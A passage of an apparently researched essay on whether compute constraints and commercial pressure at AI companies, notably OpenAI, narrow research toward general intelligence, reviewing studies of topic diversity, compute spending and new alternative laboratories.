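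Besides the compute needed to benefit from an idea, researchers may need compute to find one. Sutskever's examples, AlexNet on two GPUs and the Transformer on at most 64, suggest that they don't need much. In his interview with Patel, Sutskever added that researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but only enough compute for tiny demonstrations, which convinced nobody. He thinks today's computers are large enough to prove most ideas.

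The Transformer fits his argument well, because its advantage over the LSTM was already several-fold in the smallest experiments that Gundlach and colleagues ran. Other ideas might look bad in small experiments. Suppose a new method is half as efficient as the standard one at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but each tenfold increase in compute doubles its relative efficiency. It matches the standard method at 10¹⁹ FLOP and is eight times as efficient at 10²². A laboratory that can use only 10¹⁸ FLOP per test will reject it.

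Small experiments can also make an idea look better than it is. Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". In a well-documented case, Kaplan and colleagues advised favouring larger models over more training text, an error that later researchers traced partly to the small size of the models in their experiments.

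Some ideas don't work until models are good enough. Reinforcement learning, for example, can't begin until the model finds some correct answers. A thousand attempts will give about a hundred successes to learn from if the model solves one problem in ten, but probably none if it solves one in a million. Someone who tried reinforcement learning on a model as weak as GPT-2 could reasonably have concluded that it was useless.

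Forethought argues that ideas become easier to find as compute grows. If no one had discovered the Transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would be so much better than an LSTM at today's scale that researchers could hardly miss it. They would need less skill in choosing what to try because the results would be clearer.

### Can more researchers make up for less compute?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily research labour and research compute can replace each other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough compute for 100 experiments. If the elasticity is high, hiring another 100 researchers helps even with the same compute, because they can design smaller or more informative experiments. If it is zero, each researcher needs their own experiment,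 so the new researchers add nothing without more compute.

In the baseline model, labour and compute were strong substitutes. A second model accounted for the fact that experiments near the frontier need more compute as frontier models grow. There, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was about zero.

Suppose a useful test must use 1% as much compute as the largest training run, and that run's compute grows fivefold a year. Each test then needs five times as much compute every year, so a laboratory whose research compute grows 2.5-fold a year can run only half as many tests as the year before, however many people it hires. This limit does not apply if small tests predict large results well enough.

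Whitfill and Wu warn that their data was limited, especially on research compute and wages, and the two models produce nearly opposite results from it. Their study is therefore more useful for identifying the main question than for answering it. That question is how well researchers can predict large-scale results from small experiments.

### AI systems as researchers

How much AI systems could speed up AI research also depends on how much progress comes from computing power and how much from ideas. Copies of a model can supply far more labour than a company could hire, but they do not supply chips for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models a feedback loop in which better AI helps to find better algorithms, which lead to better AI. The loop weakens if any of several other inputs runs short: human labour for any research that AI can't do, inference compute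 to run AI researchers, experimental compute to test their ideas, and training compute to turn the results into a new model.

Evidence from the companies is hard to interpret. Claude writes more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions, for example, but this is evidence about labour. If experiments were the main constraint on progress, the share of code that AI writes could rise from 10% to 90% with only a modest effect on how fast methods improve.

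Ho discusses whether the loop could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of hardware. In the usual model, this depends on whether doubling total research effort more than doubles efficiency. If it does, each round of improvement makes the next one faster, but if efficiency less than doubles, the process fades out. Existing estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Ho thinks they use too low a figure for past progress, and correcting this would make acceleration more likely. But they also credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, and correcting that would make it less likely. On balance, he expects compute to be a strong constraint, and puts the chance of something like a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a year at about 15%.

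Improving data may be one of the easier parts to automate. Patel and Han report researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past improvements in training text came from trying different selections and measuring the results. AI systems could run many such tests. Patel and Han's own study needed no more than 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, which one GPU can perform in about seven hours at the chip speed in the earlier training run example. AI researchers would still need large training runs to find out whether the selections that work best at that size also help a frontier model.

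## Whether published AI research has narrowed

Sutskever, Jones and Chollet all complained that AI researchers had crowded into one method, but they spoke mostly from experience. Several groups have sorted hundreds of thousands of published papers by topic to find out whether AI research has become less diverse and whether companies are responsible.

### How to measure diversity

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos tried this in *A narrowing of AI research?*, published in 2020 and revised in 2022. They downloaded 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, where researchers share papers before peer review. Almost 89,000 of these had at least one of four labels for AI and machine learning. To catch uses of AI in other fields, they added papers whose abstracts used terms such as "deep neural network" unusually often.

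A program then grouped words that tend to appear in the same abstracts and treated each group as a topic. One group included "recommendation" and "recommender systems", and another included "revenue", "ads" and "click". It found 750 topics. Klinger and colleagues dropped 193 of them, mostly because those topics consisted of phrases common in all academic writing. A paper can cover several topics.

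They measured diversity in three ways:

- Balance is how evenly papers spread over the topics.
- Weitzman diversity adds up how different the topics are from one another, regardless of how many papers each one has.
- Rao-Stirling diversity combines the two, so it is high when many papers are on topics that differ a lot.

Two topics count as close if they often appear in the same papers. Rao-Stirling diversity multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adds up the results. Counting each pair in both orders gives the average distance between the topics of two papers picked at random.

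Suppose the distance between image recognition and image generation is 0.2, and the distance between image recognition and theorem proving is 0.9. Three imaginary fields would then get these scores, where balance is the chance that two random papers are on different topics:

| Papers in the field | Balance | Weitzman | Rao-Stirling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% image recognition, 50% image generation | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
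| 50% image recognition, 50% theorem proving | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 90% image recognition, 10% theorem proving | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.16 |

If most researchers leave theorem proving, turning the second field into the third, balance and Rao-Stirling diversity fall by almost two-thirds. Weitzman diversity stays at 0.9, and would even if only one paper in a thousand were still about theorem proving. Weitzman diversity therefore shows whether an alternative survives, while the other two measures depend on how much work goes into it.

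### Growth followed by stagnation

Klinger and colleagues found that balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017. Weitzman diversity rose earlier and then also levelled off. One version of it fell in 2020, possibly because the data covered only part of that year.

The diversity of AI research increased at the start of the deep learning boom, as researchers applied the new methods to more subjects. It later mostly stagnated, which is a weaker change than the "narrowing" in the paper's title. Klinger and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the analysis with a broader definition of AI, a different way of finding topics, and the same number of papers from each year, though some versions showed a decline at the end.

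They also found that topics had moved closer together. In a network that linked topics appearing in the same papers, the average path between two topics fell from 5.8 steps in 2013–2016 to 5.2 in 2019–2020. Research on computer vision and language grew, while methods based on symbols and logic became less prominent.

Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, date the change earlier. They sorted 494,311 papers from AI conferences and journals between 1990 and 2021 into 150 topics. Inequality between the topics' shares of papers fell until about 2012 and then rose. They think it may have risen because deep learning overshadowed other work.

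The two studies' findings therefore conflict for 2012 to 2017. One possible reason is that 94% of the AI papers in the arXiv sample appeared after 2012. If researchers from new subfields were only then starting to use arXiv, the sample would have become more diverse even if AI research had not. Sampling the same number of papers from each year doesn't correct for this, because it doesn't change who posted them. Conference and journal papers are less likely to have this problem, so the earlier date deserves some weight.

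More recent data covers computer science as a whole. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the words and technical terms in pairs of papers from 2015 to 2025. Computer science papers became more alike almost every year, while mathematics and physics papers hardly changed. This trend in computer science started well before ChatGPT and seems to have slowed slightly since 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the growing similarity to researchers gathering around deep learning and generative AI.

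But computer science can become less diverse without AI research doing so. If AI's share of computer science papers rises from 20% to 60%, the chance that two randomly chosen papers are both about AI rises from 4% to 36%, even if AI research is as varied as before. Some of the similarity between papers may also come from their format. In biology and medicine, much of the apparent loss of diversity disappeared once Bekkerman and colleagues removed standard phrases such as licensing statements. Computer science papers have become more standardised too. Between 2015 and 2025, the share with a "Related Work" section rose from 32% to 66%.

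### Company papers and university papers

Klinger and colleagues repeatedly sampled 1,000 papers from after 2015 that involved a company and 1,000 that did not. The company papers were less diverse on every version of every measure.

The difference was less clear when the researchers compared individual organisations. They looked at 188 companies, universities and other institutions with at least 75 AI papers each, and adjusted for the year and the number of papers. Companies scored lower on eight of nine versions of the measures, but only two of the differences were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The gap looked larger when the model also included a separate baseline for each organisation. That result is hard to interpret because no organisation switched between being a company and being another type of institution, so the data can't separate the effect of being a company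 from the baseline.

Company papers were more likely than other papers to be about recommendation systems, advertising, efficient use of GPUs, or reinforcement learning. Universities focused more on medical imaging, healthcare, pandemics, and law and ethics. MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, along with Google and Microsoft, were among the institutions with the least diverse research topics, though the estimates for individual institutions are very uncertain.

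CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looked at a decade of papers from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft and found that the companies often focused on very different subfields of AI. This is evidence that large companies don't all do the same research, and they can be diverse as a group even if each one is narrow. However, companies in different subfields can still use the same method, since Transformers are now used in both language and vision systems. CSET also found that none of the six seemed to be prioritising few-shot learning, which aims to learn a task from a handful of examples. If general intelligence means efficient learning, this neglect matters more than how similar the companies' subfields are.

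### How much influence companies have

Companies published too few papers to change the field's mix of topics much by themselves. Suppose 60% of company papers and 40% of other papers are on popular topics. If companies' share of papers rises from 10% to 20%, the popular topics' share of all papers rises only from 42% to 44%.

Companies could have a larger effect if other researchers follow them. Klinger and colleagues used citations to measure this. Papers involving a company had about 26 citations on average, compared with 14 for other papers. After allowing for topic, year and number of institutions, company papers still received about twice as many. Klinger and colleagues also found that 60% of company papers had a university co-author, and that the universities that worked most with companies were among the most cited.

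However, a citation doesn't show that a paper changed what someone worked on. A researcher who uses Google's software to study hospital records may cite Google without becoming more interested in its research topics. Evidence from joint papers also suggests that universities keep some control. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) studied two major conferences from 2010 to 2023 and found that academics led most of the collaborations with companies, and that the content of these papers did not differ significantly from that of other papers.

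### Researchers and resources

Companies gained a large share of the field's people and equipment during the same period. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson report in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that 21% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. These figures are approximate because they come from a survey with a response rate of 61–83%, according to Our World in Data's *Employer of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada*. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021, when their image-recognition models were on average 29 times as large as universities' models.

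The share of new AI PhDs going into industry may since have fallen. According to a summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% from 2022 to 2024, and the new PhDs took jobs in academia. If 70 out of every 100 graduates had gone into industry before, and all 22 additional graduates went into academia, industry's share would have fallen to about 57%, still well above the 2004 level.

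Industry's share of all AI researchers grew more slowly than its share of new ones. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* summarises a study that used US Census data to follow 42,000 AI researchers. By 2019, 68% worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. Pay is an obvious reason. The threshold for the top 1% of earners rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in academia.

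Researchers who moved to companies published 65% fewer papers a year and filed more than six times as many patents. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) estimates that moves to top technology firms reduce the number of published AI papers by about 1,000 a year.

Moving to industry may also change the papers that researchers do publish. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers' work became more influential when they moved to industry, but that this gain faded with time. A later article by Jurowetzki and others, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that the novelty and impact of researchers' work tended to fall after the move.

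The decline could happen even if joining a company had no effect on a researcher's work. Companies mostly hire young researchers who have just done highly cited work. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a 2025 paper's estimate that such researchers were 100 times as likely to move to industry the following year as ten-year veterans with average citations. Suppose a researcher's papers usually get 20 citations, but one gets 200 and leads to a job offer from a company. Later papers will probably get about 20 again, whether or not the researcher accepts.

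Companies may also keep their employees' best ideas secret. In that case the published papers would become less novel even if the research did not.

### Research that nobody outside can read

This secrecy affects every study of published papers. In *The U.S. AI Industry's Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing*, Heston and Page used data from 2020 to show that companies sought more AI researchers without publishing more AI papers. Since then, frontier developers have become more secretive. The United Nations University reports that companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had stopped disclosing details such as training code or dataset size for several of their largest systems.

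Published papers could make AI research look more or less diverse than it is, because some work is never published. If a company has 900 people working in secret on language models and 100 who publish papers about robots, biology and chip design, its papers will look far more varied than its research as a whole. If a company publishes only on language models while secretly testing other methods, its research will look narrower than it is.

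Hiring can distort how the whole field looks in the same way. Suppose researchers write 60 papers a year on a popular method and 40 on alternatives. Companies then hire the researchers who wrote 20 of the popular-method papers, and these researchers keep working on the method but stop publishing. Published papers are now split 40 to 40, so the field looks more balanced, although nobody has changed what they work on. The loss of 1,000 papers a year that Miserocchi and colleagues estimate could therefore hide some narrowing.

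Counts of frontier developers' papers are rare and cover only part of their research. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, for example, found 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 on how to develop AI safely. That is between two and three a month for the three companies together, but the count is little help in judging how they divide the rest of their research.

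### Did companies cause the change?

*Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reviews studies that link companies' growing presence in AI research to a concentration on fewer tasks and methods. The link could exist even if companies didn't influence anyone's choice of topic. Deep learning worked much better than older methods in the 2010s, which gave university researchers good reason to concentrate on it and would have attracted companies to the field at the same time.

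Companies may also hire people who already work on popular topics. Miserocchi and colleagues provide some evidence of this by comparing authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised an author's chance of moving to a top firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. If conferences favour popular topics, companies that recruit from them will end up with a narrow group of researchers even before telling them what to work on.

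Poleg's *Corporate Participation in AI Research by Topic* compares 2016–2020 with 2021–2025 and finds that companies' participation varies sharply between topics. The growth of company research in particular topics is similarly ambiguous. Companies may have made those topics popular, or entered them because they were already popular.

Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that their results are descriptive and suggest tracking researchers who move from universities to companies. Such a study would need a comparison group of researchers who stayed at universities and had similar topics and recent success. If deep learning rose from 60% to 80% of the movers' papers, and from 60% to 75% of the papers of those who stayed, the move could explain only five of the 20 percentage points.

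Researchers who move to companies may still differ from those who stay, for example by being more interested in large models. Conference decisions could help separate the effect of the job from such differences, because luck partly determines which borderline papers are accepted. A study could compare authors whose borderline papers were accepted with those whose papers were rejected, to test whether acceptance leads to more company jobs and, through them, to narrower topics. But only about 20 to 60 of every 1,000 accepted authors would move because of the acceptance, so the study would need a very large sample. Acceptance could also encourage authors to stick with a topic whatever job they take. To check this, researchers could repeat the comparison in years when companies had frozen hiring. If acceptance narrowed authors' topics just as much in those years, company jobs would not be the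 reason.

Tracking researchers who move to companies does not show how companies affect everyone else. To study that, one could compare what students work on in university departments that lost a professor to a company and in similar departments whose professor turned down an offer. A government could also give free computing time to some qualified applicants by lottery. If the winners switched to large neural networks and the losers did not, a shortage of computing power must have been keeping some university researchers on other methods. Some of the diversity in university research would then result from that shortage rather than from a deliberate search for alternatives.

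None of these designs would reveal unpublished research. To study it, researchers would need confidential access to companies' records of the staff time and compute spent on each project.

### Narrower topics and general intelligence

AI research could narrow without slowing progress towards general intelligence. Many of the topics that make university research diverse are applications such as reading medical scans. If researchers left those topics to study how machines learn, topic diversity would fall while work on general intelligence grew. Conversely, a field that used one kind of neural network for 500 different jobs would look very diverse by topic, even if it did little work on general intelligence.

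Papers on the same topic can also contain different ideas. Two papers about language models may share most of their vocabulary even though one is about making a model larger and the other is about a new way for it to learn from experience. Klinger and colleagues note that their measures use relative shares and so may miss growth in the range of ideas when the whole field is growing. They add that some diversity may be unhelpful, for example if researchers stay with an old method because they never learned the new one.

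Klinger and colleagues give three reasons for preserving diversity. Researchers can switch to an alternative if the main method turns out to have serious flaws. Some fields, such as education and medicine, may need methods other than deep learning. And new methods often combine ideas from different traditions, as Go programs did when they joined neural networks to tree search, a much older technique.

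If the aim is to have an alternative ready when the field needs it, its share of papers matters less than whether enough people work on it to sustain it. Klinger and colleagues suggest that future studies look for the minimum amount of work a research topic needs to survive. Weitzman diversity comes closest to showing whether alternatives survive, and in their data it mostly levelled off instead of falling. But that measure counts a topic even if only one paper covers it, and keeping the idea usable may take a whole research group.

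## How AI companies divide their resources between products and research

Frontier developers publish too little for their papers to show what they work on. Estimates of compute spending and accounts from employees provide some of the missing information, mostly about OpenAI.

### The "code red" at OpenAI

In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Google had released Gemini 3, which did better than OpenAI's models on independent tests, and Anthropic's Claude was getting better at writing code. OpenAI also had to show investors that it could earn enough to justify a $500 billion valuation.

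In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. The report, which The Irish Times also published as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, drew on accounts from ten current and former employees. Researchers at OpenAI have to ask senior managers for computing "credits" to start a project. Several people close to the company said that managers had often refused recent requests from researchers who did not work on language models, or had given them too few credits to test their ideas properly. A former senior employee said that people outside the main projects felt like second-class citizens.

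Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this description. He said long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment" and included hundreds of projects that researchers started themselves. He also argued that releasing products improves research because researchers get feedback sooner.

Both accounts could be true, because the employees were complaining mainly about a loss of research diversity and Chen answered with the total amount of research. If OpenAI spent 60% of its compute on long-term research, all of it on language models, Chen would be right that most compute goes to long-term research, but a researcher with a different approach would still get none.

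The employees spoke anonymously, and people who lost arguments over resources may be more willing to talk to journalists than those who won. Still, ten people described the same shift, and managers could have brought it about through the credit system. One person familiar with OpenAI's research said the company was getting "really big gains" from treating language models as an engineering problem, though original research had become difficult there. Concentrating on language models may therefore have been a good decision, even if it left less room for other ideas.

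### Why Jerry Tworek left

Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, left OpenAI in January 2026 after almost seven years. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*, he was part of the core group behind the reasoning models o1 and o3. He told colleagues he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI".

Tworek wanted to work on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it already knows. Rzeczpospolita's *Polski naukowiec z OpenAI chce zbudować własne imperium. Miliard dolarów na start* (2026) explains that today's language models stop learning when their training ends. Developers therefore have to retrain them periodically. Continual learning fits the definition of general intelligence as efficient learning better than the one based on breadth.

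People close to Tworek told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders had refused his requests for more computing power and staff, and that this ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. But people familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's specific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language model architecture was more promising. Wired gave a similar account, according to Rzeczpospolita, but Wired and the Financial Times may have spoken to some of the same people.

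The refusal may therefore have had little to do with money. A nonprofit laboratory with a limited number of chips and a chief scientist who shared Pachocki's views might also have refused. Many customers would pay for a model that keeps learning on the job, so OpenAI probably did not reject the idea for lack of demand.

Commercial pressure can affect which research projects go ahead even when managers judge them only on scientific merit. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute, and its researchers propose ten projects that each need 10 units. If customers use 30 units, the laboratory can run the seven most promising projects. If customers use 60 units, it can run only four, and must drop the other three even though managers think as highly of them as before.

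Tworek's career also shows that OpenAI has backed new methods. He helped develop its reasoning models, which were a major change in how the company trained and used AI. But they were built on OpenAI's existing language models and improved its main product. A method that replaced those language models would have been a much bigger risk.

The Financial Times linked two other departures to the change in strategy, but they are weaker evidence that commercial pressure diverts research from general intelligence. Andrea Vallone had led research on how models should behave, including towards users who became attached to ChatGPT. Tom Cunningham, an economist, suggested that OpenAI's economic research was becoming less impartial and more promotional.

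### The end of Sora and other "side quests"

In March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told employees that the company was pausing all "side quests" to focus on coding and business users. A week later OpenAI said it would close Sora, the video-generation app it had launched the previous September. According to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*, the company decided to close the app because it used a lot of computing power, lost money and created legal risks, such as copyright claims, just as OpenAI was preparing for a possible public share sale.

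Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reports that Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, and Kevin Weil, who ran a research initiative called OpenAI for Science, announced on April 17 that they were leaving OpenAI. The company moved Weil's team into its other research groups. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* calls this a dismantling but says the team's work will continue.

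Closing Sora freed relatively little computing power. The app's users had fallen from about a million to fewer than 500,000, and it cost about $1 million a day to run. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $137 million a day, so Sora's running costs were less than 1% of the total. The closure is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of a large shift in resources.

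The effect of Sora's closure on progress toward general intelligence depends partly on how OpenAI used the freed chips. Using them to train a model that can write software, analyse data and operate other programs would have moved resources from a narrow product to a broader system, while using them to answer more requests from paying programmers would not have directly helped research on general intelligence. Sora was also a commercial product, so keeping it running would not have protected research from commercial pressure.

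The main reason to regret the app's closure is that video may teach a model things that text does not. To generate a convincing video of a glass falling off a table, a model has to predict how the glass moves and what happens when it hits the floor. A system that acts in the physical world needs similar knowledge, and LeCun's work on world models rests on a related idea. But OpenAI could continue the research without the app, though it would lose customers and their feedback.

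### How OpenAI spends its computing power

OpenAI's spending shows more clearly how much its products compete with research. According to documents OpenAI shared with investors, which Epoch AI used for its analysis, the company's 2024 spending included $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was only part of the research compute cost, which OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion. It then combined training and research into $5 billion of research and development (R&D), because it did not know how OpenAI separated them.

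Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between R&D and inference. OpenAI's planned 2026 compute budget of $50 billion was about three times its 2025 budget, which implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, with about $8 billion for R&D. Epoch AI also cites an earlier projection of about $9 billion for R&D.

| Year | R&D compute | Inference | R&D's share |
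|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $5 billion | about $1.8 billion | about 74% |
| 2025 | $8–9 billion | $8–9 billion | about 50% |

R&D's share of OpenAI's compute budget fell by about a third, but spending on it rose by 60–80%. Inference spending grew more than fourfold. So products took a growing share of compute without reducing the total available for research.

These figures are approximate because the 2024 documents included a forecast for the last three months of the year and presumably left out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

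They also make Chen's claim harder to interpret. If about half of OpenAI's compute went to inference in 2025, long-term research could hardly have received most of the total, even if every experiment counted as long-term. His claim could still be right if he excluded inference or if the split had changed by early 2026.

#### Most R&D compute goes to experiments

A final training run produces the version of a model that a company releases. To estimate what OpenAI spent on these runs, Epoch AI looked at each model it released or announced over about a year. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days of training and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle values on a logarithmic scale give:

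63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

OpenAI's final training runs cost about $500 million in total, or roughly 10% of its spending on R&D compute. It spent the rest on experiments, unreleased models, basic research and using models to generate training data.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, whose share sales had required them to disclose their spending:

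| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments because they can copy what worked for the leaders. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to show whether it is right. The shares also measure money, not calculations. Chips often sit idle between experiments or while researchers fix a failed run, so a dollar spent on experiments usually buys fewer calculations than one spent on a final run.

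Competition can make a final training run smaller even while the R&D budget grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, and thinks market pressure probably discouraged the company from taking the time for a larger run. But counting experiments, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

Similar breakdowns for Google and Anthropic are harder to find. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind used the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100 chips, Anthropic 1.2 million and OpenAI 1.7 million, but it does not split the Google DeepMind and Anthropic totals between research and products. Google DeepMind's total could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders cannot tell how Google shares its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other AI products.

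### Why research compute says little about new approaches

R&D compute includes work on the product a company already sells. Suppose a company spends $8 billion on R&D compute in a year:

| Use | Spending |
|---|---|
| Testing smaller versions of its next language model | $4 billion |
| Having existing models write training text | $2 billion |
| Reinforcement learning experiments for coding | $1 billion |
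| Final training runs | $800 million |
| Testing a different way for machines to learn | $200 million |

The company uses 90% of its R&D compute for work other than final training runs, but only 2.5% for an alternative method. Another company with the same amount of R&D compute could use half of it for alternatives, and an outsider who knew only their total R&D compute could not tell the two companies apart.

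Early experiments can need little computing power, so a company can devote a small share of its compute to new ideas without neglecting them. If OpenAI gave 50 teams 64 chips each, the total of 3,200 chips would be about 0.2% of the computing power it had at the end of 2025. The number of teams free to choose their own methods may therefore be a better sign of how seriously a company pursues new ideas than their share of the chips.

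Research becomes expensive when a method looks promising on 64 chips and its inventors need several thousand to test whether it still works at a larger scale. The Financial Times' sources said some researchers did not get enough compute to validate their work, which could happen even at a company that starts hundreds of small projects. To judge how open a company is to new approaches, an outsider would need to know how often it scales up such projects, and whether the ones it scales up are all improvements to language models.

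### Laboratories built around other approaches

Researchers who cannot get resources at a large company can try to raise their own money. The most extreme example is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which had raised $3 billion by November 2025. When Patel asked that month how SSI would make money, Sutskever said it was focusing on research and the answer "will reveal itself".

On July 27, 2026, SSI announced a large investment from Nvidia and said it would use the money to increase its compute tenfold within 12 months. According to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026), SSI said its research was now "worth scaling". The companies did not disclose the amount. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts SSI's total funding at $7 billion, but Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* lists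 funding rounds of $1 billion, $2 billion and $5 billion, which add up to $8 billion.

This fits Sutskever's argument that a laboratory can test new ideas without the largest computers, but also supports Patel's point that a promising idea eventually needs much more compute. Outsiders cannot check whether SSI's research is worth scaling because, according to Xataka, the company has kept its work almost completely secret, including the design of its system. In August, Globes reported that SSI might soon unveil a language model. If it does, its approach may be closer to its competitors' than Sutskever's criticism of scaling suggests.

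Tworek founded Core Automation after leaving OpenAI. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* describes the company's plans to develop learning methods that go beyond pre-training and reinforcement learning, and designs that scale better than Transformers. The company wants its models to learn continuously and need a hundredth as much data as today's models, and it plans to start by automating its own research.

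Tworek initially sought $500 million to $1 billion. Sacra's *Core Automation* reports that the company raised $100 million in its first round at a valuation of $1 billion, with Nvidia among the investors. Axios (2026) reported that by August 2026 Core Automation was seeking up to $500 million more and had hired researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. So far, the company is better known for its goals and fundraising than for any result.

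Other new laboratories are working on how machines learn. Flapping Airplanes estimates that people need 100,000 to a million times less data than current models, according to The Decoder. It is considering changes as basic as replacing gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights. Hooker, who described the hardware lottery, co-founded Adaption Labs to develop models that adapt to new tasks cheaply. She told Fortune (2026) that making models larger was bringing diminishing returns. LeCun's AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, founded by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, are also seeking alternatives to today's language models.

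The reported funding of four of these companies varies enormously:

| Company | Money raised | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| SSI | $7–8 billion | Superintelligence, by an undisclosed method |
| Flapping Airplanes | $180 million | Learning from far less data |
| Core Automation | $100 million, with more sought | Continual learning and automated research |
| Adaption Labs | $50 million | Cheap adaptation to new tasks |

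Together, they have raised about as much as OpenAI planned to spend on compute in two months of 2026. That is enough for many small experiments, and it shows that some investors will pay for research without a product. But these investors expect a return eventually, and they may lose patience if competitors' language models keep improving.

The new laboratories also depend on existing hardware. Nvidia has invested in both SSI and Core Automation, and SSI will use Nvidia's latest chips, called Vera Rubin. A method that runs poorly on those chips would be difficult to test at scale, even at a laboratory with no customers.

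A new AI company may still use much the same approach as larger ones, as Thinking Machines Lab does. Founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, it raised $2 billion in 2025. Its Inkling 2 Small, released in November 2026, is a mixture-of-experts model, and the company credits its progress partly to more efficient pre-training and a large reinforcement learning run. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* adds that the reinforcement learning included hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks.

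Researchers also move between large companies, and some return to them from startups. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that in 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Meta lost several of the researchers it had recruited for its superintelligence lab, some of them to OpenAI. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, left and was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI. Top researchers say they want computing power and the freedom to choose their approach, and some apparently still find the better combination at a large company.

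Governments have also begun to fund AI research that goes beyond language models. The UK is providing £30 million for the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), which will develop such AI for uses such as robotics and healthcare. According to Ntumba's *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*, it is one of two laboratories that will share £60 million. BOLD's researchers don't need to find customers, but their whole grant would cover less than a day of OpenAI's planned spending on compute. They will probably need a company or a much larger grant to test any promising method they discover at the scale of a frontier model.

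## Whether commercially built systems have become more general

Companies' research budgets don't show what kind of systems the research produces. If commercial pressure draws developers away from general intelligence, their systems should keep improving at the tasks customers pay for, such as programming, but stall on tasks that neither customers nor developers had in mind.

This prediction tests only part of the critics' complaint, because systems could become more general even as research methods became less varied. But if systems stopped improving on unfamiliar tasks, that would be strong evidence for the critics, and rapid improvement would count against their claim that the favoured method is a dead end.

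### Puzzles that test learning

Most AI tests reward knowledge as well as the ability to learn. A model that has read thousands of law exams will probably pass the next one, even if it learns slowly. Chollet designed his 2019 ARC puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, to remove that advantage. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. The system must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

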